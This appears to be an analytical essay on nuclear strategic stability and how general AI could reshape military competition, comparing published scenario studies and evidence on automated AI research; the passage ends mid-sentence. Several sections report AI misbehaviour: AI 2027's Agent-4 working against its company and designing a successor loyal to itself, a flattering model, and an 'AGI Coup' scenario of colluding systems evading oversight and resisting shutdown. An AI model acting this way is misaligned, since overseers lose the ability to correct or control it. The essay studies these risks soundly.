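# Strategic stability and human control when general AI shapes military and diplomatic affairs

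## What strategic stability is and what general AI could change

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed rival has a reason to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis or to enlarge or improve its nuclear force. Strategists usually call the first part crisis stability and the second arms-race stability. The idea took shape in American nuclear strategy in the late 1950s. *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, Kurita's chapter for Japan's defence research institute, gives the same two conditions.

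Governments use the phrase more loosely. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) cites three uses identified by Edward Warner, a US arms-control negotiator: the narrow one above, the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear states, and peaceful relations in general. Russian officials have extended the term to conventional forces, and some Chinese scholars doubt that it applies between powers of unequal strength. Only the narrow sense is worth keeping, because in the wider senses "destabilising" means little more than "bad".

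Acton would narrow the definition further, to changes in nuclear posture that a state makes because it fears a rival's first strike. The two kinds of stability then become the same problem on different timescales. A frightened state can put its forces on alert within hours, as China did in October 1969 when its defence minister feared a Soviet nuclear attack. It can move existing weapons within months. Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that Washington had examined a first-strike plan the summer before. It can also build submarines and mobile launchers over several years. Fear of a first strike has led states to do all three, though it has never led to nuclear use.

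Each side's fear of a surprise attack can increase the other's. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) describes a homeowner and a burglar who meet with guns drawn. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may still shoot because he suspects that the other is about to shoot for the same reason.

Second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage, weakens that logic. When both sides have it, neither can expect to win by striking first, a situation strategists call mutual assured destruction. The United States and the Soviet Union secured it by putting missiles in hardened silos, or on submarines and other launchers that are hard to find. They also had to protect nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders order, carry out or withhold a nuclear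 strike. Pollack, a nonproliferation analyst, pointed out in a 2017 talk that a state can also protect vulnerable missiles by preparing to launch them on warning of an attack, but that a false warning could then start the war.

Coercion is the use of threats, of which retaliation is one kind, to stop a rival from acting (deterrence) or to make it act (compellence). Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* distinguishes the two by who must move first. A state that deters sets up its threat and waits, indefinitely if the threat works, while a state that compels has to begin an action and stop it when the rival complies, so it needs a deadline and a clear statement of how much compliance is enough. Both depend on assurance. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that standing still is safe. A rival that expects an attack whatever it does has more reason to strike, and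 to do so soon.

### A model of the decision to strike first

A small calculation shows why the survival of retaliatory forces matters so much. Suppose that a state in a crisis can strike or wait. If it strikes first, it destroys part of the rival's arsenal and suffers whatever the rest can do in return. Call that loss L1. If it waits and the rival strikes, it suffers a larger loss, L2. If it waits and nobody strikes, it loses nothing. Let p be the chance, in the state's own estimate, that the rival will strike. Waiting then costs p × L2 on average, while striking costs L1. Striking first pays when

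p > L1/L2.

If L2 is 100 and the rival's retaliation would still do 80 units of damage (L1), the threshold is 0.8. Leaders who want to limit their losses will wait unless they think an attack is more than 80% likely. If new technology lets the state find and destroy most of the rival's weapons before launch, so that L1 falls to 20, the threshold drops to 0.2. Leaders who thought an attack 25% likely would then have reason to strike first, and an ambiguous radar track might create that suspicion even if neither side's intentions had changed.

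Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, worked out the general version at RAND, the American research institute, and called the threshold the "critical risk". If N is the value of no nuclear war, F the value of striking first and S the value of suffering the first strike, the critical risk is (N − F)/(N − S), which reduces to L1/L2 when N is zero. The longer form also covers states that expect losses without a nuclear war. Ellsberg's examples were losing a limited war, allies or prestige. If a state expects to lose 10 units this way, and L1 is 20 and L2 is 100, its threshold falls from 0.2 to 10/90, or about 0.11.

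He also used the scheme to test the seemingly sensible policy of basing slow, unprotected American missiles in Europe. These missiles would slightly increase the retaliation a Soviet attacker had to fear. But they would be easy targets and useful mainly for an American first strike, so they would lower both thresholds by raising Soviet losses from waiting too long and improving the American outcome from going first. Submarines and hardened or mobile missiles have the opposite effect because they raise an attacker's L1 without adding much to their owner's ability to disarm the rival.

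Later RAND work fits this pattern. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) found that cutting the number of weapons did little for stability and could harm it, because the types of weapon and their basing mattered more than the total. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) concluded that a nationwide missile defence on either side would generally reduce stability. A defence that stops the few missiles left after a first strike lowers L1, just as better targeting does.

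The model treats p as fixed, whereas in Schelling's account each side's fear raises the other's. A technology that cuts one state's L1 also gives its rival a reason to expect an attack, so the rival may become the more nervous of the two. The model also omits emotion, bad advice and misperception, which Acton thinks earlier modellers neglected partly because they were hard to quantify. It includes only an all-out strike, although Acton thinks a limited nuclear attack, meant to frighten the rival into backing down, is much more likely. Finally, it has only two players with one kind of weapon, whereas Pollack counted at least five pairs of nuclear rivals in 2017 and also pointed to conventional missiles and anti-satellite weapons that could hit the sensors and command systems nuclear forces rely on.

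Governments also want things other than a high threshold. Some American strategists prefer that adversaries worry about a disarming first strike, because they think the worry discourages conventional aggression. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* recalls that Schelling himself advised President Kennedy on nuclear coercion in the Berlin crisis while he was developing the theory of stability. Acton responds that a narrow definition makes this trade-off visible, so people can debate it.

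### General AI and superintelligence

General AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can do. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many writers define these terms differently, and the choice of definition can move a forecast arrival date by decades.

*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares several forecasts. The *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. In June 2026, LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, gave a median date of 2050 for AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the human cost. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tracked a narrower milestone, the "Automated Coder", which is AI so useful that the leading company would rather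 fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A defence ministry could cite the first forecast to justify emergency measures and the second to justify further study, without noticing that they concern different systems.

Differing definitions don't explain the whole gap. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that most people had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. This is a reason to treat LEAP's 2050 date as late, even by its own strict definition. By November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) was reporting expert opinion that superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027.

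Some researchers want to replace the label with a test. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI from 0% to 100% on tests adapted from human psychology. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the systems scored in 2025 failed that standard because their abilities were uneven, with long-term memory a notable weakness. For strategic stability, this unevenness may matter more than the total score. An AI that failed a memory test could still locate missile launchers well enough to cut L1, and one that matched an educated adult in everything might not change any military balance. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold potentially unknowable and expect advanced AI to transform militaries and economies whether or not anyone can say when it was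 crossed.

### Three routes from AI to relations between states

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI published in February, describes three routes by which AI could affect relations between states: force and deterrence, the resources behind national power, and the understanding of the strategic environment. It draws on earlier studies and on interviews with 18 named people, mostly former US officials and leaders of American laboratories. None was a Russian or Chinese official. The paper sets out possibilities but does not measure AI's effect on stability. Its central finding is "deep technical uncertainty", and none of the interviewees was confident of predicting the future. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot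 add four-digit numbers.

General AI could affect force and deterrence mainly by speeding up science. Faster research could yield better stealth materials, new ways to break codes, longer-lasting drones, or sensors that expose missile submarines. In the threshold model, these advances change L1 and L2. Experts disagree about how much faster research will go. Pruet and colleagues cite both Microsoft's aim of fitting 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25 and a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that good predictions from wrong theories could slow science down. Military planning is based on experience of the historical pace of research, so it assumes neither a speedup nor a slowdown.

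They are most concerned about computing power. They ask whether a state with ten times its rival's AI computing capacity would make discoveries decisively faster, and they give the example of two states, one of which is permanently behind. The leader can race ahead or agree to rough parity, and the laggard can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. If the benefits of AI grow gradually, the laggard loses more by attacking than by waiting. If they come abruptly, waiting may mean facing a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and to keep doing so. An attack can then look like the smaller loss. This is the same situation as Ellsberg's bad peace, except that the first target would probably be a data centre instead of a missile silo.

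*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to contrast a race to AGI with nuclear deterrence. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the rival, D the damage if it fails, and I the loss from making the attempt at all. To justify striking, the prize must be worth at least (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With I at zero and D at 100, that is 900 when π is 0.1 and only about 11 when π is 0.9, so a country whose rival has a credible second strike has more reason to wait. In a race to AGI, the paper argues, waiting is not safe in this way, because the winner dominates the loser in every field and the loser has nothing left to retaliate with. That conclusion assumes AGI would neutralize existing arsenals. If the loser's submarines still work, the nuclear formula still applies. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) relies on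 a weaker assumption, that an early lead in AI might speed up the next advance and so widen. The mere prospect of this feedback loop could tempt rivals to act before it starts.

The remaining route is through what states know about one another, which the model represents as p. AI might use unprotected information to infer secrets, such as what a cabinet has probably decided or a weapons principle that a clever enough physicist could rediscover. A state could also make important discoveries inside a small data centre without outsiders noticing. Pruet and colleagues think both could happen together. Better knowledge could calm a crisis by showing a state that its rival is harmless, or worsen it by showing that the rival is beatable.

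### Five questions for comparing futures

These concepts yield five questions to put to any account of a world with general AI.

1. Who gains? One state might pull ahead, several might keep pace, or power might pass to companies or to the AI systems themselves.
2. Does a human veto last? A human veto is the power of an identified person to stop a strategic action, with the time, information and technical means to use it. A person with a button and thirty seconds may not have one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence, can empty the veto even when there is time.
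3. How does coercion change? AI could make threats more believable or assurances less so. It could alter brinkmanship, which is coercion by deliberately raising the risk of a disaster that neither side wants. It could also create new things to threaten: under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime, states would sabotage any rival AI project that threatened to bring dominance.
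4. What can rivals verify? Verification is the means by which one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. Inspectors can count missiles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that AI has no comparable physical measurement that would reveal a harmful system in advance.
5. Who is accountable? When an AI system has shaped a decision to use force, someone must still have to explain it and face the consequences, and some other body must have the evidence and the authority to insist.

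## Eight futures compared

This section applies the five questions to eight scenarios from *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report written to make policymakers think about large changes before they happen. The scenarios are not predictions. In each one, AGI has either arrived or been stopped.

The research team began with the academic literature, found it thin on theory, and added statements from industry, journalists and technologists. They also borrowed from assumption-based planning, a RAND method in which planners list the assumptions under a plan and choose signposts, events that would warn them an assumption was failing. They assumed throughout that AGI is possible and will be transformative. The team then tested and revised draft scenarios through 26 confidential interviews with AI researchers and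 geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers. The interview script listed five outcomes, none of which was a war between states or a standoff between two AGI powers, so the team must have added both later. Interviewers asked which outcome was most likely, but the team published themes from the answers rather than a count. It chose the final eight scenarios for the size of their consequences, and describes such impacts as "perhaps unlikely but significant".

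A grid organizes the scenarios by how many actors lead AGI development and by who gains power from it.

| | The US gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely (decentralized) | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads (centralized) | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

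### The assumption under each scenario

In the "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" future, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI. Military defence keeps pace with offence, so no sudden imbalance appears. The United States and its allies pull ahead by adopting AGI quickly and keeping advanced chips from China and Russia. This outcome depends on allied cooperation, because the United States doesn't control the chip supply chain alone. It also depends on whether a technical lead brings geopolitical advantage. Pavel and colleagues are unsure that it would, since a fast follower might get the same benefits.

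In the New '90s scenario, AI favours attackers because it finds software flaws much more easily than it fixes them, so the US government takes direct control of development instead of letting the technology spread. Other countries build AGI more than a year after the United States does and put it to use years later. This scenario requires the United States to need the rest of the world far less than it does in the coalition scenario, and its rivals to be too weak to challenge it.

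In the Cold War 2 scenario, the United States and China have roughly equal AGI. This counts as a gain for US adversaries because the United States loses its clear economic and military edge. Both countries deploy automated weapons while they quarrel over Taiwan and the South China Sea. The scenario requires AGI to be too expensive for smaller players but available enough that neither power can deny it to the other.

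The Authoritarian Advantage scenario depends on AGI suiting centralized rule. China uses AGI to watch its citizens and replace low-skilled workers, then sells surveillance systems abroad, while unemployment and unrest preoccupy the United States. A loyal, truthful AI adviser could also solve a long-standing problem for dictators, whose subordinates tell them what they want to hear.

If AGI is cheap and easy to build, the result may be The Wild Frontier. In this future, chips spread, companies publish powerful models or thieves steal them, and governments face corporations, criminals and political radicals that have their own AGI.

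The AGI Coup can happen only if AI systems acquire goals that their makers did not intend, human oversight fails, the systems collude, and together they are able to overthrow governments. Pavel and colleagues cite some evidence for the first three conditions, though none of it shows collusion on anything like this scale. They call the fourth difficult to assess.

In The Corked Bottle, an AI accident frightens governments into a treaty that restricts AGI and opens data centres to international monitors. The United States and China both sign it and then cheat. This future depends on the accident coming early and on AGI staying expensive enough that only a few actors could build it.

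In Mushroom Cloud Computing, the war scenario, China fears falling permanently behind and takes drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan, whose factories make most advanced chips. Pavel and colleagues compare this with Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor under American sanctions, but note that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and deep ties to the world economy. China acts because it believes, perhaps wrongly, that its rival's lead will be decisive, and because it hopes to end that lead by seizing or destroying key parts of the AI supply chain.

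Chip restrictions widen the American lead in the coalition scenario but help drive China to war in Mushroom Cloud Computing, and the grid gives no way to tell which to expect. An attempt to reach The New '90s could also end in war, though the grid lists war as a separate future. Before the United States became dominant, there would probably be a period when China could see the American lead growing and could still act against it. In the first-strike model, that is when China would seem to have the most to lose by waiting.

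### The scenarios on the five questions

The table applies the five questions to each future. Its entries restate what Pavel and colleagues wrote, except those marked "inferred", which follow from a scenario's assumptions.

| Scenario | Who gains? | Does a human veto last? | How does coercion change? | What can rivals verify? | Who is accountable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The US and its allies | Inferred: yes, if AGI stays reliable | Allies withhold chips; offence and defence stay balanced | Unspecified institutions monitor compliance | Inferred: companies, to US and European regulators |
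| Cold War 2 | China, by reaching rough parity | Inferred: barely, as automated forces shorten decisions | Regional disputes carry more risk of miscalculation | Little; informal talks between experts might help | Inferred: each government, at home only |
| The Wild Frontier | Companies and other nonstate actors | People cannot assess everything the systems do | Inferred: deterrence weakens as attackers multiply | Inferred: almost nothing, with so many developers | Inferred: often nobody, as harm is hard to trace |
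| The Corked Bottle | Nobody decisively | Inferred: yes, while states deploy AI cautiously | Either side could break the treaty to seek dominance | Data centres, but patchily | Inferred: few people, as secret programmes escape scrutiny |
| The New '90s | The US | Inferred: yes, but only in American hands | Washington decides who gets access | Inferred: very little about the US programme | Unspecified "governance arrangements" |
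| Authoritarian Advantage | China | Inferred: the leader keeps one but leans on AI advice | China wins influence with technology and investment | Inferred: little | Inferred: nobody at the top, as repression improves |
| The AGI Coup | A coalition of AGIs | No; the systems are too essential to turn off | Inferred: governments cannot guarantee their own threats or promises | Inferred: chip counts would miss collusion between AIs | Inferred: developers, who can no longer repair the harm |
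| Mushroom Cloud Computing | Nobody; development stops | Inferred: yes; people choose to attack | China uses or threatens force to end an AI lead | Inferred: too little to correct exaggerated fears | Inferred: leaders, if their institutions survive |

Half of the 40 entries are inferences, including seven of the eight on accountability and six of the eight on the veto. Pavel and colleagues mostly ask which country or group holds AGI, and much less often who inside a government may use it. The New '90s would be a very different world if a president could order an AI-assisted attack alone than if Congress had to agree. Even where they mention oversight, they give few details. They cite the democratic coalition as an example of governance that depends on trust between major powers, although the coalition's policy is to keep AGI from two of them.

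The first column also doesn't measure stability. Cold War 2 is a bad outcome on this scale because the United States loses its advantage, but two powers that can both retaliate may have little reason to strike first. The New '90s is a good outcome, but it gives one state an offensive technology, which could make other nuclear powers fear a first strike. Neither scenario's description mentions nuclear forces.

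### Futures that the grid leaves out

In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office brought about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives to Ottawa to discuss AI in 2030. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, report what they considered. The organizers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of controllability and three numbers of leading developers (many, two or one). That gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, of which they kept five:

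- AI Stall, in which AI hardly improves but spreads widely
- Precarious Precipice, in which it comes close to AGI
- Hypercompetition, with two or more controllable superintelligences
- Hyperpower, with only one
- Rogue ASI, with one or more that nobody can control

The Ottawa set separates futures with two developers from those with many, which fixes a weakness in the RAND grid. The grid puts Cold War 2 and The Wild Frontier in the same row, although deterring one known rival is a very different problem from deterring thousands of groups. The Ottawa set also adds AI Stall, a future without dramatic technical progress. Participants still expected adoption alone to transform national security in that future. The set also includes a version of Hypercompetition in which five companies control superintelligence and governments become their clients, so people accountable to voters may no longer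 be giving the orders.

The two sets disagree about whether the world could stay at the AGI stage. Cass-Beggs and da Mota skip that stage because they expect many fast copies of a human-level system to produce superintelligence almost at once. If they are right, the parity in Cold War 2 might not last long. They think two states with superintelligence could reach a stable balance, but that the danger of war would be high until then. Participants who discussed an American Hyperpower saw nuclear confrontation as the main risk, possibly started by a rival trying to act before the gap grew too large. This resembles Mushroom Cloud Computing, but the similarity is weak confirmation because both teams drew on some of the same earlier scenarios and strategy papers.

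One of those shared sources, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story with dated events that aims for "predictive accuracy". It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, leads the race, with China two months behind. By August 2027 the White House has asked the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres, and Chinese proposals for arms control have produced no agreement. In October a whistleblower reveals evidence that OpenBrain's best system, Agent-4, is working against the company, and a joint committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, while in the other the company shuts Agent-4 down.

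AI 2027 moves through several futures in the RAND grid, beginning much like Cold War 2 and, in one ending, heading for The AGI Coup. It also shows how a human veto could fail even when the committee holding it has the authority and some of the information it needs, because the evidence is inconclusive and a rival is close behind. The story casts doubt on Authoritarian Advantage because an earlier OpenBrain model gives people the answers they want. A dictator who relied on a similar model would have the same problem as one surrounded by flattering subordinates.

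Because the assumptions are explicit, writers can change one and work out what follows. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind, after several companies appeared to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides US–China competition into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. The second phase is roughly the dangerous period before The New '90s. But CNAS warns that the phases could blur if nobody can observe AGI's arrival. A government might then attack to prevent something that had already happened, or that was still years away. CNAS also argues that having AGI would not automatically make a state dominant, because the state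 would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at an acceptable cost.

None of these futures includes a treaty that both powers keep. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for one, a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade. Cass-Beggs and da Mota mention a related possibility, a global ban that holds AI just below AGI. They think the ban would be hard to maintain, but that a world under it could be prosperous and much safer than one at a natural plateau, which any breakthrough might end. Both proposals would depend heavily on verification, which in The Corked Bottle is too patchy to build trust.

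### What scenarios can and cannot show

A scenario can be useful without being likely. "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" rests on at least five assumptions: the United States keeps its technical lead, AI earns enough to pay for its own development, the lead brings geopolitical advantage, allies cooperate, and AGI behaves reliably. If each were 80% likely and independent of the rest, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In practice they are linked, so the real figure could be higher. But adding a condition can never make a scenario more probable, even when it makes the story more convincing. This caution applies most to *AI 2027* because it is so detailed, though the detail also lets readers check later which of its predictions were wrong.

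Unlikely futures are worth studying because some would be catastrophic. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would oblige governments to prepare. This is a good reason to have a plan for Mushroom Cloud Computing, but deciding how much to spend on it compared with a plan for The Wild Frontier would require probabilities that neither team provides.

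Scenario exercises reveal at least as much about the participants as about AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which players advised the US government after an AGI appeared. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage favoured aggressive measures that would have required the government to bypass its usual processes. In Ottawa, participants who imagined China as the only holder of superintelligence found no benefits, while those who imagined an American one argued over how large the benefits would be. Some said they trusted the United States more because it was Canada's ally.

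Pavel and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits of their scenarios. They don't claim the set is complete, and they warn that its assumptions may prove false. They interviewed mainly AI experts, so technical questions may get more attention than politics, and anything the experts overlooked may also be missing from the scenarios. Their outcomes are defined by what happens to the United States and its adversaries. Interviewees disliked treating the result as an American win or loss, and the final grid allows for both sides losing. But it has no separate column for a future in which both gain at everyone else's expense, because the team folded that outcome into the first two columns. Smaller states might care about that outcome most, but they appear in the eight scenarios mainly as allies, customers or, in Taiwan's case, a possible battlefield.

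The axes also affect each other. Cheaper training would increase the number of developers and make it harder for any one state to dominate, while restricting chip exports could reduce that number. The grid therefore doesn't show that decentralization causes one outcome and centralization another. The labels are also imprecise, since Cold War 2 counts as decentralized although only two countries lead, and The AGI Coup counts as centralized although several companies build the systems that take over.

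Scenarios also go out of date. GO-Science, the British government's science office, replaced its 2023 set because AI and geopolitics had both changed so much. The new set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, combines six uncertainties into five narratives. Signposts are meant to deal with this problem, but Pavel and colleagues attach few measurable ones to their scenarios. Participants in Ottawa asked for objective milestones with a planned response to each, and CNAS recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems. The cost of reproducing a leading model would be a sensible first measure. If it fell quickly, The Wild Frontier would become more plausible and Cold War 2 less so, whatever Washington and Beijing intended.

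## The view that one state could gain a decisive lead

The New '90s and Hyperpower futures both assume that one country could get so far ahead in AI that no other could catch up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. Its best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that countries with superintelligence will completely dominate those without it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that democracies may be able to turn superior AI into a durable advantage.

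People who share this expectation disagree about what should happen. Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to win the race, Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to deter one another from trying to win it, and several contributors to *AI 2027* want the whole industry to pause.

### What counts as decisive

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across every lever of power and to keep that position indefinitely. To gain this advantage over a nuclear power, a state must also reduce the retaliation it expects to a level its leaders could accept, which means a very low L1 in the first-strike model.

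Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* defines a decisive advantage as one that gives a state a negligible chance of failing, and an "overwhelming" advantage as one that also lets it win with negligible losses. By these definitions, the United States could have a decisive advantage over China and still risk losing cities by using it. A government in that position would probably be almost as cautious as nuclear powers are now, so "overwhelming" is the more useful standard.

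Ordinary superiority falls well short of complete or permanent dominance. The United States has the world's strongest armed forces, but it has failed for decades to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 didn't stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin, and it ended when the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949. Economic dominance isn't enough either, because a state still has to turn wealth into power over someone who resists. South Korea can't dictate terms to North Korea even though its economy is dozens of times larger.

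### How a small lead could become permanent

The argument has four steps, each with its own requirements.

1. AI automates AI research. Progress then depends on how good the AI is and how many copies a laboratory can run, and much less on the supply of skilled people. For this to happen, AI has to be good at choosing experiments as well as coding them, and the laboratory needs enough chips for both the automated researchers and their experiments.
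2. A small lead grows. The laboratory with the best automated researchers is the first to build better ones. Each advance has to speed up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. The leader also has to keep its secrets, because a rival that steals the model gets the same researchers.
3. The leader turns its AI to science, industry and weapons. Advances made on computers have to carry over to physical things that someone must test, manufacture and deploy, and the government has to be willing and able to adopt them.
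4. Rivals cannot recover. The leader stops their AI programmes by threats or force, which means it must be able to neutralize their nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do this. The political scientist James Fearon, in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, thinks it could not. The leader also has to keep control of its own AI, an assumption that Amadori and colleagues consider central to the doctrine.

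Aschenbrenner argues that a technological lead can be decisive without miraculous weapons. His main example is the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. An American-led coalition of roughly equal size defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, sensors and early stealth. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

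A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace, so a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of weapons development, but a six-month lead would equal only five. Aschenbrenner also says that a lead of mere months could be enough, but that would require much faster progress, with AI going from roughly human level to far beyond it in those months. The leader might then use superhuman hacking to disable a rival's forces before building anything new. The Gulf War is also an imperfect precedent for permanent dominance, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and Saddam Hussein stayed in power until 2003.

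Industrial growth would take longer to matter but could widen the gap further. Aschenbrenner thinks automated labour could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. If two economies started out equal and one grew by 30% a year and the other by 3%, the first would be about ten times the size of the second after a decade. It could afford missile interceptors and drones in numbers its rival couldn't match. Patell and Guest call the military capabilities in such accounts speculative. Coates, whose definition of decisive advantage they use, concludes in a forthcoming work that even the only state with powerful AI would be unlikely to gain such an advantage.

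### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The automation of AI research is the part of the argument that people can test now, and OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on it in autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, succeed at research tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

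Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, grades the company's research work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task when it does most of the work from high-level instructions while a person supervises. It did none of the measured work with full autonomy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI did the work, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. The rise since February is too large to dismiss as a grading error, but it would be more convincing if Claude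 had not done the grading.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. After studying Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

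Counting unreleased models also changes the result considerably. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. A foreign government that relied on public releases might therefore have missed the acceleration and underestimated the American lead.

### The November 2026 forecast

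METR's estimate changed the AI Futures Project's forecast more than any other evidence did. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

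They read METR's report as implying that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They then used several methods to project the trend:

- Extending recent gains in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, puts the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027.
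- Extending Anthropic's automation figures gives late 2027.
- Extending staff members' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of their main model that match the 1.7 estimate gives a median of February 2027, or later if the runs must also match a slower pace in May 2026.

These methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because much of the evidence comes from one company. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, but thought these were unlikely to change the main conclusions.

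The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved a long way in a short time. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the less demanding Automated Coder milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Around the same time, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and later revised the figure to 75%. By November they thought the AI-driven speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. Progress can be behind on the earlier measures and ahead on this one, but it's hard to treat any single date as settled. It is safer to conclude that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is now a serious possibility and that governments should plan for it.

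### From finished tasks to faster progress

How much agents speed up research depends on both their success rate and the share of researchers' time that the tasks normally fill. Suppose that agents finish 46% of researchers' tasks of a given kind and take up none of their time. If such tasks filled the whole working day, researchers would have 54% of their work left and could work 1/0.54, or about 1.85, times as fast. If the tasks filled half the day, they could work 1/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.54), or about 1.3, times as fast.

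Research also needs experiments, and those need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to
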